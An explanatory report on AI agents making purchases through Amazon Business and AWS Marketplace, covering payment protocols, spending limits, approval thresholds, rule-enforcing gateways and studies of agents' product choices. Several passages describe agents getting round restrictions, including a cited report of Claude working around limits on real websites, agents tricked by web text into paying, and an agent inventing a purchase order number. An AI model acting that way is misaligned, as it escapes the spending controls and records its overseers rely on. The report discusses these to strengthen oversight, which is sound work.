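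An agent that reorders on its own judgement decides whether the company needs more, which product to buy and whether to wait for a better price, all of which a schedule or a rule fixes in advance. A company with developers could build such an agent itself, because Amazon's ordering interface accepts any valid request, whether a simple rule or an AI model produced it. Amazon Business offers a connector for AI assistants, but it only searches and reads technical documentation. Sending an outside agent to browse the store like a person is risky. In March 2026 a federal court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against the AI company Perplexity, blocking its shopping agents from Amazon accounts, according to Distribution Strategy Group's *Amazon Business Deploys AI Across Procurement* (2026).

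### Printer paper for 40 offices

Suppose a firm has 40 offices that each use ten boxes of printer paper a month, at $40 a box. The firm needs 400 boxes a month and expects to pay $16,000. One month, the usual seller has only 250 boxes, the price is changing, and one office has closed for repairs.

A schedule sends ten boxes to every office, even the one that is closed. It can't make the 250 boxes last longer, and the price gets checked only if an employee happens to look at it.

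Ordering software with a 20% safeguard, which sets a limit of $48 a box, handles the price better. If the price rises to $46, the orders go through and the firm pays $2,400 more for its 400 boxes. At $50, Amazon rejects all the orders, and the offices will run out of paper unless someone responds.

Another setting lets Amazon fill the shortage with the same product from other sellers, usually the cheapest first. If they charge $45 a box, the other 150 boxes bring the total to $16,750. If the setting is off and each office orders separately, the first 25 offices, which may include the closed one, get all their paper and the last 15 get none.

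The price safeguard is also weak if the firm's software, which supplies the expected price with each order, copies the last price paid. The limit then rises with the market, and three increases of 20% in a row would take the price from $40 to about $69 without a rejection. The firm should compare prices with a figure that someone reviews, such as the price in the annual budget.

An agent could do better than either method. It could skip the closed office, use printer page counts to estimate how much paper the other offices have left, and send the 250 boxes to those that would run out first. If the usual brand reached $50, the agent could switch to another at $43. If the price fell to $32, it might buy two months' supply, provided it knew which offices had room to store the paper.

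The same freedom lets the agent make new mistakes. A box often holds five reams, or packets, of paper. If the agent calculates that an office needs 50 reams but orders 50 boxes, the firm's bill rises from $16,000 to $80,000. The price safeguard does not reject the order because the unit price is correct. Amazon can also check the order total, but it compares the total with the amount the agent expected, which contains the same error.

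The firm therefore needs at least one limit that the agent can't set. A rule that sends orders above $1,000 to a person would catch this mistake, because each office's order would come to $2,000 instead of $400. It wouldn't stop an agent from ordering twice as much paper as needed, because each order would cost only $800. The firm would spend an extra $16,000 without anyone seeing a request for approval.

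For buying paper, the agent is probably only slightly better than a well-designed rule, since offices use similar amounts each month and running out is a nuisance at worst. An agent can help more when needs change quickly, as with cleaning supplies during a flu outbreak. But past orders are a poor guide then, so the agent's mistakes are also likely to be larger.

### "Autonomous procurement" and the promise of control

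Amazon executives spoke repeatedly at Reshape 2025 of a long-term shift toward "autonomous procurement". Digital Commerce 360 reported that they meant systems that do more of the filtering, checking and recommending before a buyer steps in, so the term could apply even at a company where people still make every purchase.

At the same conference, executives promised that customers would stay in charge. Doug Gray, Amazon Business's vice president of technology, said that businesses want "AI's speed, without losing control". Shelley Salomon, who runs Amazon Business, wanted to reduce the time spent on routine decisions "while still maintaining control". Amy Worth, a director of Amazon Business in the UK, made a similar case in August 2026. She said in TechRadar's *'AI has the potential to fundamentally reshape the role of procurement'* that AI removes administration "rather than replacing expertise".

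Users still make every buying decision and do most of the work of carrying it out, so the tools fit the promise of control better than the word "autonomous". In November 2025, systems that anticipate when a department will reorder were still on the roadmap, with no date. Amazon released no usage figures for the tools it had launched.

The Reshape 2026 programme included more on agents, with sessions on agentic procurement and on "smart approvals and AI-powered controls" (Calvert, 2026, *The Reshape 2026 agenda is live*). These are conference sessions, not products, but smart approvals could change how much control people have even if no agent ever places an order. If an AI model selects which orders a manager needs to see, the manager no longer controls the orders that go through without review.

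Amazon already lets AI act with fewer interruptions for sellers than for business buyers. In *Amazon gives sellers an even smarter Seller Assistant and a new plugin*, Westmoreland (2026) announced in September that Amazon's assistant for sellers can restock and change prices around the clock, within limits the seller sets and with a full record of its actions. Amazon may have moved more cautiously with buyers because an agent that reorders for a company spends from many managers' budgets and has to follow rules that differ between departments, while a seller usually risks its own money on its own stock. Buyers' habits may matter as much, since people still started most purchases in wholesale distribution in April 2026, according to Distribution Strategy Group.

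## How an agent completes a purchase and pays

Accepting an offer commits a company to pay, but the payment may come weeks later. If an agent accepts a one-year software contract on 3 January, the commitment starts that day, even if the invoice arrives in February. A finance department that checks only payments will find out about the contract too late to refuse it.

On AWS Marketplace, purchase and payment can be separate steps or a single step. Through the Agreements API, an agent accepts an offer and AWS bills the company afterwards. Through x402, the agent's software authorises a payment each time the agent uses a service, before the service delivers anything.

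### Accepting an offer through the Agreements API

An agent that uses the Agreements API first looks up a product's offers and terms through a companion service, the Discovery API. It then requests a quote and accepts it. The quote lists each charge and when it is due, and can include estimated tax.

In a sample from AWS's *CreateAgreementRequest*, a buyer requests 5 administrator accounts and 10 read-only accounts for 12 months. Each group costs $50, so $100 is due on acceptance. The sample also lists a later charge with no amount, probably for pay-as-you-go use. A program that only added up the listed amounts would count this charge as zero, but the company could end up owing more than $100.

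To accept the quote, the agent sends back the quote's identification number. The only other information it can send is a purchase order number for each charge, according to AWS's *AcceptAgreementRequest*. The agent doesn't need a card or bank account, because AWS invoices the company under the terms of the agreement.

The purchase order number lets an accounts clerk match the invoice to an approved order. The agent can supply it on acceptance or add it up to three hours before the charge date. If an administrator makes the number compulsory, AWS refuses any purchase without one. But the checks AWS lists cover only whether the number is present and in the right format. An agent could invent one that looks valid, so the buyer's finance software should issue the number.

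AWS also refuses an acceptance if the quote has expired or the seller has withdrawn or republished the offer. The agent then needs a new quote, so it can't commit the company to terms that have changed since it checked them. AWS can also refuse if the company already has an active agreement for the same product. This should prevent a duplicate purchase if an agent loses its connection and tries again, but it won't stop two agents from buying rival products that do the same job.

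A buyer can increase the number of users during an agreement, but AWS doesn't allow changes that would lead to a refund. An agent that orders 500 accounts when it needs 50 can't use the API to get the money back for the other 450. If the price per user is the same either way, the agent should start with the lower number, because it can usually add more later.

A company can also let an agent collect quotes without letting it accept them, because AWS has separate permissions for the two actions. A procurement officer can then accept the quote the agent has prepared.

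### Paying for a single use with x402

Some services charge per request, such as for one company's credit record or one newspaper article. When AWS launched AgentCore payments, it expected these charges to typically be under $1 or fractions of a cent. Approving and matching a two-cent invoice would cost far more than the data.

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, developed x402 for payments between programs. The name comes from a status code, a number that a website returns with its reply. The best-known code is 404, for a page that the website can't find, and 402 means "Payment Required". With AgentCore payments, a purchase has six steps, which AWS's *Process a payment* sets out for developers:

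1. The agent requests a page or a piece of data from a paid service.
2. The service replies with the 402 code, a price, a currency, an address to pay and a time limit. In AWS's sample, the price is ten cents and the limit is five minutes.
3. Payment software attached to the agent intercepts this reply and passes it to AgentCore.
4. AgentCore checks the price against the agent's remaining spending limit. If there is enough left, it signs the payment digitally, which authorises the transfer.
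5. AgentCore returns the signed payment as proof, and the payment software repeats the original request with the proof attached.
6. The service checks the proof and sends the data.

The AI model initiates the request, but ordinary software handles the payment. By default, this software pays automatically, so the model may open a link and spend money without evaluating the price. Developers can turn off automatic payment and have a person, or a program with its own rules, approve or reject each price.

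At first, AgentCore payments supported only fixed prices under x402. In August 2026 AWS added a variable option, in which the agent authorises a maximum and the service charges for actual use. This suits AI services priced by the length of their answers. An agent might authorise five cents for a summary that ends up costing two. The buyer has to trust the seller's measurement of use, and a seller that always charged the full five cents would stay within the authorisation.

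A successful payment also doesn't show that the service delivered anything. AWS's *ProcessPayment* lists only one status for a payment, which means that AgentCore has generated the proof. The status would be the same if the service took the money and returned an empty page, so a company needs to compare its payments with what the agent received.

### What AgentCore payments adds

AgentCore payments keeps a digital wallet's secret keys away from the agent, enforces spending limits outside the AI model, and records the payments. If a developer connected an agent to a wallet without AgentCore, the agent might hold the keys itself, and its spending limit might be only a sentence in its instructions.

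According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments is now generally available*, the company stores the keys in a separate service and uses short-lived tokens to instruct the wallet provider. An attacker who tricks the agent into revealing everything it can see won't get the keys. But the attacker could still lure the agent to a worthless paid page and collect the price, because the agent can trigger a payment without seeing a key.

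The spending limit restricts how much such an attacker can take. Telling the model to stay below $50 is weak protection, because AI models can mistake text on a web page for permission to spend, or pay twice after a failed connection. AgentCore instead uses ordinary code to keep the running total and reject any payment that would exceed the limit, so nothing the model reads can change the calculation.

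Each limit applies to a payment session, which normally covers one interaction with an agent and ends at a set time. AWS's *Create a payment session* describes the budget as optional, so a session has a limit only if the developer sets one. The developer can also attach an identifying token to each payment to prevent double payments, but this works only if the software sends the same token when it retries.

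AgentCore sends payment logs to CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, and has dashboards that show how many payments succeed and their average value. The average can hide an unusually large payment. If an agent makes 3,000 payments of two cents and one of $30, the average rises only to about three cents, so whoever reviews the logs should also look at the largest payments.

### A $50 limit and 5,000 requests

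The figures in this example are invented. A data service charges $0.02 for each company record. A firm asks an agent to update the addresses of 5,000 suppliers and gives the payment session a limit of $50. The whole job would cost $100.

The agent's 2,500th payment brings the total to $50. AgentCore rejects the next one because it would raise the total to $50.02, over the limit. The firm now has a list that is only half updated. If the agent went through the suppliers alphabetically, the file still shows old addresses for those near the end, and an employee who opens it may not notice.

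The firm's own software determines what happens next. It could stop and ask a person whether the other half is worth another $50. It could also open a new session automatically, but then the agent could keep spending $50 at a time. Even without automatic new sessions, ten employees who each start one session could spend $500 between them, so a firm also needs a company-wide budget.

The agent could have detected the problem before starting. AgentCore gives it a tool for looking up the session's budget, and the developer could instruct it to estimate the cost of the full job first. Such an estimate matters more with x402 than with the Agreements API, because a quote for a fixed-price contract shows the total, while a 402 reply shows only the price of one request.

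The agent may also get fewer than 2,500 records. If each request takes two seconds, a one-hour session allows only 1,800 requests, which cost $36. If 100 replies get lost and the agent pays for them again, the $50 buys only 2,400 records.

### A digital wallet or the AWS bill

AgentCore payments originally required a digital wallet from Coinbase or Privy, a subsidiary of the payments company Stripe. Agents pay from the wallet in a stablecoin, a digital token whose issuer aims to keep its value equal to the dollar's. A person has to authorise the wallet and fund it before the agent can pay, and can add money with a credit card.

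Since 30 November 2026, developers have also been able to charge x402 purchases from AWS Marketplace to the company's existing AWS bill.

| | Agreements API | x402 with a wallet | x402 with the AWS bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical purchase | A subscription or contract | One request for data | One request, or another x402 product on the Marketplace |
| Source of the money | The company's AWS account | A wallet funded in advance | The company's AWS account |
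| When the company pays | When AWS bills it | Before each use | When AWS bills it |
| What the seller needs | A Marketplace offer | A service that accepts a supported payment protocol | Marketplace registration, a review and AWS's x402 software |

Paying through the AWS bill is easier for a finance department because nobody has to open a cryptocurrency wallet, keep it funded or explain thousands of tiny transfers to an auditor.

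A wallet is safer than an AWS bill in one respect, because an agent can't spend more than the wallet contains. If a developer forgets to set a session limit and the wallet holds $200, the company can lose at most $200. An AWS bill has no balance to limit spending. AgentCore's session limits probably apply to purchases on the bill too, because they use the same payment feature, but Haranas doesn't confirm this. A company should test it with a session limit of a few cents before letting an agent make larger purchases.

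The wallet also works with more sellers than the AWS bill, which can be used only for selected Marketplace products. In May 2026 agents could search a Coinbase directory of over 10,000 paid services that accept x402, and most of the companies behind them need no prior dealings with AWS. AWS has since added a second protocol, the Machine Payment Protocol, which Stripe helped write.

### What the seller has to do

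To accept payment from wallets, a seller's service must return a price and recognise proof of payment. The seller can build this itself or use an intermediary. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, has a gateway that lets those sites' owners charge agents for each request.

AWS requires registration, a review and x402 software before a seller can sell to agents through AWS Marketplace, so an existing listing isn't enough. A company's agent may therefore find a product on the Marketplace but be unable to buy it this way.

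In return, the seller can reach companies that would never open a cryptocurrency wallet. The buyer benefits from the review because it knows that AWS has registered the seller, whereas a wallet address alone doesn't identify its owner. AWS also filters the Coinbase directory, using signals such as social proof, description quality and availability, but a popular, well-described service could still have inaccurate data.

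### Approving the exact items and total

On 29 November 2026, AWS announced a checkout for consumer purchases by agents, with Stripe, PayPal and Amazon Pay. The buyer approves the exact items and the total. Someone who sets a session limit instead knows the most the agent can spend, but not what it will buy.

Suppose a shopper approves one pair of shoes in size 42 for $90. That approval doesn't cover size 43, a second pair or an extra $12 for delivery. An agent with a $150 session limit and no other restrictions could still buy size 43 or pay the extra $12 without asking.

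Approving each of the 2,500 supplier records separately would make no sense, because at five seconds each, someone would spend almost three and a half hours approving $50 worth of data. A $20,000 software contract justifies a few minutes of a manager's time, and holding an Agreements API quote until the manager agrees provides this check.

The check may still protect a company less than it protects a shopper. Someone buying shoes for themselves will notice if the size is wrong, but a manager who sees a quote for 500 sign-in accounts could approve the exact items and total without knowing that the website needs only 50. The quote would be more useful if it included the original request and the agent's reason for choosing 500.

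## How companies set budgets, rules and approvals

A manager can question a quote for 500 sign-in accounts only if a company rule sends it to a person before the agent accepts it. Matt Yanchyshyn told Shao that buyers are responsible for setting such rules on AWS Marketplace. He also considers speed most important right now. AWS charges sellers fees on the Marketplace, so it has a commercial interest in rules that let companies buy more and faster.

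### Six kinds of control

The word "guardrails" covers several controls that do different jobs. Suppose a company lets an agent buy tools for its website team.

| Control | What it does | Example | Amazon feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | Sets money aside for a purpose | $3,000 a quarter for website tools | Agent budgets on AWS Marketplace; the company's existing AWS budgets |
| Spending limit | Blocks a purchase that would take spending above a ceiling | $500 per session | AgentCore payments |
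| List of approved products | Restricts what the agent may buy, whatever the price | 40 tools that the security team has checked | Private Marketplace |
| Approval rule | Decides which purchases go to a person first | Anything above $1,000 | Marketplace buying policies |
| Pre-authorisation | Lets the agent make a defined class of purchases without asking | Free trials of the 40 tools | Marketplace agent settings; account permissions combined with Private Marketplace |
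| Audit record | Shows afterwards what the agent bought, under which rule and with whose approval | A log entry with the product, the price and the manager's name | AgentCore logs; CloudTrail, AWS's log of account activity; purchase orders |

Neither Shao nor Haranas reported whether an agent's Marketplace budget blocks purchases that exceed it or only tracks spending. If it only tracks spending, a team could exceed its budget and not find out until the bill arrives. A company should test this with a very small budget first.

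Spending limits and approval rules also handle large purchases differently. If the agent tries to buy a $600 tool, a $500 limit blocks the purchase, but an approval rule set at $500 sends it to a manager, who may approve it. A company that wants to allow exceptions needs both, for example approval above $500 and an absolute limit of $2,000.

A list of approved products doesn't control price or quantity. For example, the security team may have approved a sign-in service without anyone deciding how many accounts the company needs.

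### What the Amazon features control

Private Marketplace, which AWS introduced in 2018, lets a company's administrator choose which products each of its AWS accounts can buy. Separate account permissions determine which people and programs may subscribe. AWS advises procurement teams to require approval for contracts with significant financial, operational or legal risk, and to let engineers subscribe to specified products by themselves. A company can extend this form of pre-authorisation to an agent by giving the agent an engineer's permissions.

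Those permissions may be broader than the company intends. In March 2026, AWS added permission to handle cancellation requests to its standard permission set for managing subscriptions. An agent with that set could probably agree to cancel a service the company still uses, so a narrower set is safer.

Marketplace buying policies are newer, and AWS has disclosed little about the conditions they can include. An older, separate feature, AWS Marketplace Storefront, gives some idea of how such policies work. An administrator sorts buyers into groups, and each group's policy determines whether a request needs manual review. AWS says buyers without a group follow the storefront's default policy. If buying policies work the same way, a company should make its default strict, because it would apply to any agent that someone forgets to assign to a group.

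Since December 2025, administrators have been able to require purchase order numbers for some types of offer and pricing and not others (AWS, 2025). According to AWS's *Configuring organizational procurement settings*, the change takes a few hours to reach all users, and the requirement doesn't cover certain AI models that customers buy through the Amazon Bedrock console. An agent with access to that console could therefore make some purchases without a purchase order number.

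On Amazon Business, a company can set a spending limit on orders (Amazon Business) and require approval above it. If a company marks a category as restricted, buyers see a warning but can still order from it unless the administrator has also added an approval step, according to Amazon Business.

Amazon Bedrock Gateway, which AWS announced at re:Invent, lets a company set a dollar limit on what each user or group spends running AI models, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026). The limit doesn't cover purchases, so an agent could stay within a $20 limit on model use and still buy a $20,000 product.

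Audit records are useful only if they identify the agent. If ten agents share one set of permissions, the log may show that one of them bought a database but not which one. AWS has announced separate identities for agents, which KBY Technologies lists among the new controls, most of them in preview. Until the feature is widely available, a company can give each agent its own account role.

### Why an instruction is not a limit

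An agent will usually follow a spending limit written into its instructions, but only a limit set in code outside the model, such as the session limits in AgentCore payments, can force it to comply.

AgentCore has had such a control for tools in general since March 2026. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway that intercepts each request from an agent to a tool and checks it against the company's rules. In AWS's example, an agent asks to refund $450 on an order. The gateway identifies the agent, the refund tool and the amount, and checks them against a rule that allows this agent to refund less than $500. It permits the $450 refund but would refuse one of $500.

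Brooker (2026), an AWS engineer, argues that no prompt or stored memory can bypass a rule at the gateway. The rule also stays in force if the company switches to another AI model. Models themselves don't always stop at a restriction. Anthropic (2026) reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction.

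An outside limit still has two weaknesses. It applies only to requests that go through the gateway, so an agent that also has a company card and a web browser can make purchases that are never checked. It also evaluates only the information in each request, so ten refunds of $450 would all pass the sample rule even if the customer was entitled to only one.

### Whether Greenlight applies to purchases

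AWS launched Greenlight, a service that checks agents' actions against company rules, on 1 December 2026. It is still in preview. It mainly adds automated reasoning to the existing gateway rules, using mathematical logic to determine what can happen under a set of rules without testing each case.

*AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how a company sets up Greenlight. A language model first drafts rules from documents the company selects, such as its procedures and security standards, and from records of earlier agent activity. Greenlight then looks for conflicting rules and for ways the agent could reach something it shouldn't. Before accepting a rule change, the team can see which past actions it would have blocked. Once the team approves the rules, AgentCore's gateway or a separate open-source sandbox enforces them, and the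 agent can use only the tools the team has allowed.

AWS hasn't specifically said that Greenlight covers Marketplace purchases, but it probably covers some of them. Greenlight checks tool calls, the requests an agent sends to its tools. If a company's agent accepts quotes through a tool behind AgentCore's gateway, each acceptance is a tool call that a rule could block.

Greenlight rules are less certain to cover purchases through x402. Haranas reported that agents search the Marketplace through a connector in the gateway but pay through another connector in AgentCore payments, so a rule might restrict the search but not the payment. Agent Mode runs in AWS's own interface, so its checkout probably falls outside a customer's Greenlight rules.

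AWS intends Greenlight for agents that spend money. Its chief executive, Matt Garman, named moving money and booking flights among the high-stakes tasks that need this kind of control (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents*).

Rules that depend on what has already happened in a task may be the most useful addition for purchasing. In CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), Frank Dickson, an analyst at Dickson Research, listed them among Greenlight's new abilities. A company could stop an agent from accepting a quote before its security team has approved the vendor, or from buying the same product twice in one task. The sample refund rule can't do this because it applies to one request at a time.

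Preethi C N, an AWS director, said AWS's Greenlight service offers "100 percent enforcement instead of the 99.9 percent" (Millward, 2026, *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*). The figure refers to how reliably Greenlight applies a rule, not how often the agent buys the right thing. Dickson said the mathematics can prove that a rulebook is consistent but not that it is correct.

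The proof also assumes that the agent's tools report accurately. If a tool marks an unchecked vendor as approved, Greenlight will let the purchase through. A rule also covers only the spelling it uses, so one that blocks "Acme Ltd" might miss "Acme Limited". A company should therefore identify sellers by account number where it can.

Dickson advised companies to run new rules in a mode that only logs what they would have blocked, and to make a named person responsible for each rule. Until the rules have proved reliable, he would keep a person involved in any action the company can't undo.

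### Where to set the approval threshold

Requiring approval for every purchase wastes time on small ones, but requiring it for none exposes the company to large losses. The right threshold depends on five quantities:

- *p* is the chance that a purchase is bad.
- *q* is the chance that the reviewer catches a bad purchase.
- *L* is the loss if a bad purchase goes through.
- *c* is the cost of the reviewer's time.
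- *d* is the cost of the delay.

On average, a review prevents a loss of q × p × L and costs c + d. It pays when

q × p × L > c + d, or L > (c + d) ÷ (q × p).

In an invented example, 2% of an agent's purchases are bad, a reviewer catches 80% of those, and each review costs $40 and causes no delay. Reviewing 1,000 purchases would cost $40,000 and stop 16 bad ones, so the threshold is a loss of $2,500 per bad purchase ($40,000 ÷ 16). Review saves the company money only when a bad purchase would cost more than that.

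| Assumption | Calculation | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | $40 ÷ 0.016 | $2,500 |
| Delay costs $120 | $160 ÷ 0.016 | $10,000 |
| Only 1% of purchases are bad | $40 ÷ 0.008 | $5,000 |
| The reviewer catches only 10% of bad purchases | $40 ÷ 0.002 | $20,000 |
| One review can stop the same error in 50 purchases | $2,500 ÷ 50 | $50 per purchase |

The $120 delay cost could come from a project that waits two days at $60 a day. It raises the threshold fourfold, although the reviewer does the same work. A company that wants to check smaller purchases could therefore start by speeding up approvals. For supplies, waiting carries less price risk because Amazon Business holds prices and availability for 7 days while a basket awaits approval, or 14 days for customers on its larger membership plans.

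The threshold applies to the loss from a bad purchase, which can differ greatly from the price. If the company can recover half the price, it loses $2,500 on a bad $5,000 order. For a tool that connects to the customer database, the loss can far exceed the price. A refund may also be hard to get, and an agent's mistake doesn't guarantee one. AWS made refunds and cancellations easier in March 2026, but under this process the seller handles them, and the buyer reviews and approves the cancellation (AWS, 2026).

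A company can also set different thresholds for different products. Bad purchases are probably rarer among products that its engineers have used for years, so it could let an agent spend more on those than on new ones. A small firm should set lower thresholds than the formula suggests, because the formula uses averages and one large loss could put the firm out of business.

#### One error, many purchases

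Garman said at re:Invent that an agent with a 0.1% chance of error at each step will complete a 1,000-step task correctly only about 35% of the time. The figure is closer to 37%, assuming that errors are independent and that a single one ruins the task.

An error does less damage when purchases are separate, because one bad order for paper doesn't affect the other 999. At the same error rate, a batch of 1,000 would contain one bad purchase on average. Reviewing them all would cost $40,000. If the reviewer caught 80% of errors, the review would save money only if a bad purchase cost the company more than $50,000.

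A review can be worth its cost when an agent repeats a small mistake across many orders. Suppose an agent places 50 orders using a product list with the wrong pack size, and loses $60 on each. No single order is worth a $40 review, but together they lose $3,000, which is above the $2,500 threshold. Here *p* is the chance that the whole batch contains the error. If a reviewer finds the mistake in the first order, the company can correct the list before the agent places the other 49, but only if it holds those orders until the review is complete.

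A company could apply this by reviewing an agent's first purchase of each kind, and again whenever someone changes the agent's instructions or AI model. It could let later purchases of the same kind go through with occasional spot checks.

#### Very large deals

Bill Fitzgerald of Vanta told Shao that deals of seven figures or more will always involve a human. Vanta benefits when companies take reviews seriously, but the formula supports his claim. With the starting values, reviewing a purchase that could lose $1 million saves $16,000 on average, enough to pay for several days of an expert's time.

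Human review doesn't justify unlimited delay. If a project loses $2,000 for every week it waits, a ten-week review costs $20,000 in delay alone, which is more than it saves. The company would do better to keep the human approval and shorten the wait. If the possible loss is $100 million, the review saves $1.6 million on average, so even a ten-week wait would be worth it.

### Purchases that defeat simple rules

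Most approval rules compare a price with a threshold. The following cases use the $2,500 threshold and show where that comparison fails.

#### A monthly price with an annual commitment

A spending rule should use the total that the company must pay before it can leave the contract. For example, if a seller offers a product for $1,000 a month with a minimum term of 12 months, a rule based on the monthly price would allow the purchase, and the company would owe $12,000.

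A gateway rule can't apply this test when the agent accepts a quote through the Agreements API, because the acceptance contains no amount to compare with $2,500.

The company can solve this by building a purchasing tool that requests the quote itself, adds up the charges and applies the rule before accepting the offer. It shouldn't let the agent supply the total, because an agent that misread the offer would report $1,000, and the rule meant to catch that mistake would approve the purchase.

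#### A free trial that renews

A free trial costs nothing on the day the agent starts it, so it falls within any spending limit. If it then becomes a $99-a-month subscription that nobody notices for a year, the company loses $1,188. That is below the threshold, so having a person review every trial would cost more than it saves.

A better rule takes almost no extra work. The company can let agents start trials freely, require them to turn off automatic renewal where the seller allows it, and treat any paid continuation as a new purchase. If a trial ends only when someone cancels it, the agent should schedule the cancellation before starting the trial.

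The company also needs a list of agreements that are about to expire. AWS has published a sample purchasing portal that lists agreements ending within 30, 60, 90 or 180 days. A 14-day trial would appear on the 30-day list from the start, alongside annual contracts that need no attention for weeks, so listing trials separately would help.

If thirty agents each let one such trial renew, the company would lose $35,640 in a year, which is a good reason to enforce the renewal rule outside the agents.

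#### Usage pricing without a ceiling

A quote for a pay-as-you-go product can't give the total, so a rule that treats the missing amount as zero will approve every such purchase. A purchase order number identifies the purchase but doesn't limit the bill, so requiring one doesn't solve the problem. For public pay-as-you-go offers, the requirement also prevents staff from subscribing through other AWS pages, such as the one for renting servers.

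Companies can limit spending by limiting use. AgentCore's gateway can cap how much each user consumes across all the agents and tools behind it, according to an AWS post reproduced in HKU SPACE's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*. If a data service charges $0.02 per request, a cap of 1,000 requests a day limits the cost to $20 a day, or about $600 a month.

This works only when the agent itself uses the product. If an agent buys a sign-in service for a website, the bill depends on how many customers log in, and their logins don't pass through the company's gateway. The company would need to set a cap in the sign-in service. If the vendor doesn't offer one, the purchase should go to a person, who can estimate the bill for a busy month and set up an alert.

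#### Ten agents with $500 each

Ten agents with $500 each can spend $5,000 in total without any purchase coming near the $2,500 threshold. If they all follow the same faulty instruction, the company faces a single $5,000 mistake, so a person should review the instruction before any agent acts on it.

A shared budget of $2,000 would reduce the possible loss, but only if the software handles simultaneous purchases correctly. If $500 remains and all ten agents check the balance in the same second, each could then spend $500, leaving the company $4,500 over budget. To prevent this, the software has to reserve the money before an agent buys and release it if the purchase fails.

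If agents share a budget, one agent could spend most of it on the first day and leave little for the others. To prevent this, the company could limit each agent to $500 and the group to $2,000. The gateway's caps on use can't replace these spending limits, because one permitted request could be a $5 purchase or a $500 one.

#### A reviewer who approves everything

If a reviewer approves every request, *q* is zero and review is never worth its cost, however large the purchase. The company still pays for the review and waits for it, and the audit record shows that a person approved each mistake.

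Such a reviewer may have too many requests. If 98% of purchases are fine, the reviewer sees 49 good ones for every bad one and gets used to approving them. Shashi Bellamkonda, an analyst at the research firm Infotech, told CBINEWS that people who approve every action one by one will miss things over time.

A reviewer can sometimes prevent more loss by checking only the largest requests. Suppose a reviewer costs $640 a day and receives 80 requests. The 16 largest average $5,000 and the other 64 average $200. Suppose also that 2% of the requests are bad purchases, each of which loses its full price. Checking all 80 leaves six minutes for each. If the reviewer catches only 20% of bad purchases at that speed, the reviews prevent an average loss of about $370 a day, less than the reviewer costs. Checking only the 16 largest leaves half an hour for each. If that raises the catch rate to 80%, the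 reviews prevent an average loss of $1,280 a day.

Lowering the approval threshold can make a company less safe, because each extra request leaves the reviewer less attention for the others. The company can test for this by occasionally inserting a clearly wrong request, such as 500 accounts for a team of 50, and counting how many the reviewer rejects. A log of 400 approvals and no rejections isn't enough to tell whether the reviewer is paying attention, because a careful reviewer would also approve every request if the agent made no mistakes.

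## How well agents choose, and whose interest they serve

A company needs stricter approval rules if its agent often buys the wrong thing. The agent may misjudge which product fits, or it may favour a product because the sale benefits the firm that runs the agent. Testing the agent on purchases with a known right choice can reveal misjudgement. Favouritism is harder to notice because the favoured product may be adequate and only slightly worse or more expensive than another.

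### Finding the right product

Most of the evidence on misjudgement comes from simulated shops. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) used a mock store with real Amazon listings for goods such as staplers, toilet paper and washing machines. AI models chose one product from each set of eight, while the researchers randomly varied the prices, ratings, labels and positions to see which changed the choice.

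When a budget, colour or brand left only one correct product, the newest models almost never failed. They did worse when the products differed only slightly and nobody had told them what to look for. When one product was rated 0.1 stars higher than seven otherwise identical ones, Claude Sonnet 4 missed it in 28.7% of trials. GPT-4.1 missed a slightly cheaper product about 9% of the time. Larger differences led to fewer mistakes.

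Agents also served customers less well when given long lists of options. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft simulated a market in which some agents represented restaurants and others looked for a restaurant on behalf of a customer, who might want a certain dish and outdoor seating. When the researchers supplied the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. With an ordinary search, raising the number of results from 3 to 100 made customers worse off, by 4.3% with GPT-4o and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. A company whose agent searches the Marketplace's 30,000 listings should therefore filter out unsuitable products before the agent compares the rest.

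Those models are now out of date, but newer ones still find it hard to choose between products. In one test in *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 received a shopper's request and two products. It made a choice in 133 of 188 cases and matched the reference answer in 84 of those, or 63%, where guessing would give about half. The other 37% of its choices were not necessarily bad, since both products may have been acceptable. The model chose neither product in the remaining 55 cases. A buying agent could ask a person in such cases.

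### The order of the list and the speed of the offer

A product's position on the page strongly affected what the agents bought, although it has no bearing on quality. Claude Sonnet 4 picked a product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner of the mock store, and five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. GPT-4.1 picked products in the first column more often. Telling the models to ignore position hardly reduced the effect. It also persisted when Allouah and colleagues replaced the web page with a plain list of product data, which is closer to what an agent receives through a software connector.

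After an update, Gemini 2.5 Flash favored the top row instead of the bottom row. A company should retest its agent when the model changes, even if the new version has the same name.

*Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) reports the 2026 experiment closest to buying software, in which agents chose between tools in a directory. When two listings were identical, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano both favored the first by about 72 percentage points (roughly 86% to 14%). Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually picked the second.

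The order in which products were listed didn't affect GPT-5.4 nano's choice when one of the tools didn't cover the region or language the task needed. Order mattered most when the products were otherwise equivalent. In that case the buyer may lose very little, but a seller in the wrong position loses most of its sales. The firm that sets the order, which on AWS Marketplace is AWS, can therefore shift a lot of business between sellers without making any single buyer noticeably worse off.

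Speed had an even larger effect in Microsoft's simulation. Agents accepted the first offer they received in 60% to 100% of cases, and almost never accepted the third. On AWS Marketplace, a seller using express private offers can send a custom price within minutes, while a rival whose sales team writes its offers may take days. An agent that accepted the first offer would buy before the rival's price arrived.

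A company can reduce both problems with little effort. It can make the agent wait until a deadline and then compare all the offers together. It can also reverse the list of offers and have the agent choose again. If the choice changes, it depended on the order of the list, and a person or a simple rule such as "take the cheaper one" can settle it.

### Labels and sales language

Allouah and colleagues also measured how labels and ratings affected a product that an agent would otherwise pick 10% of the time:

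| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" badge from the store | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
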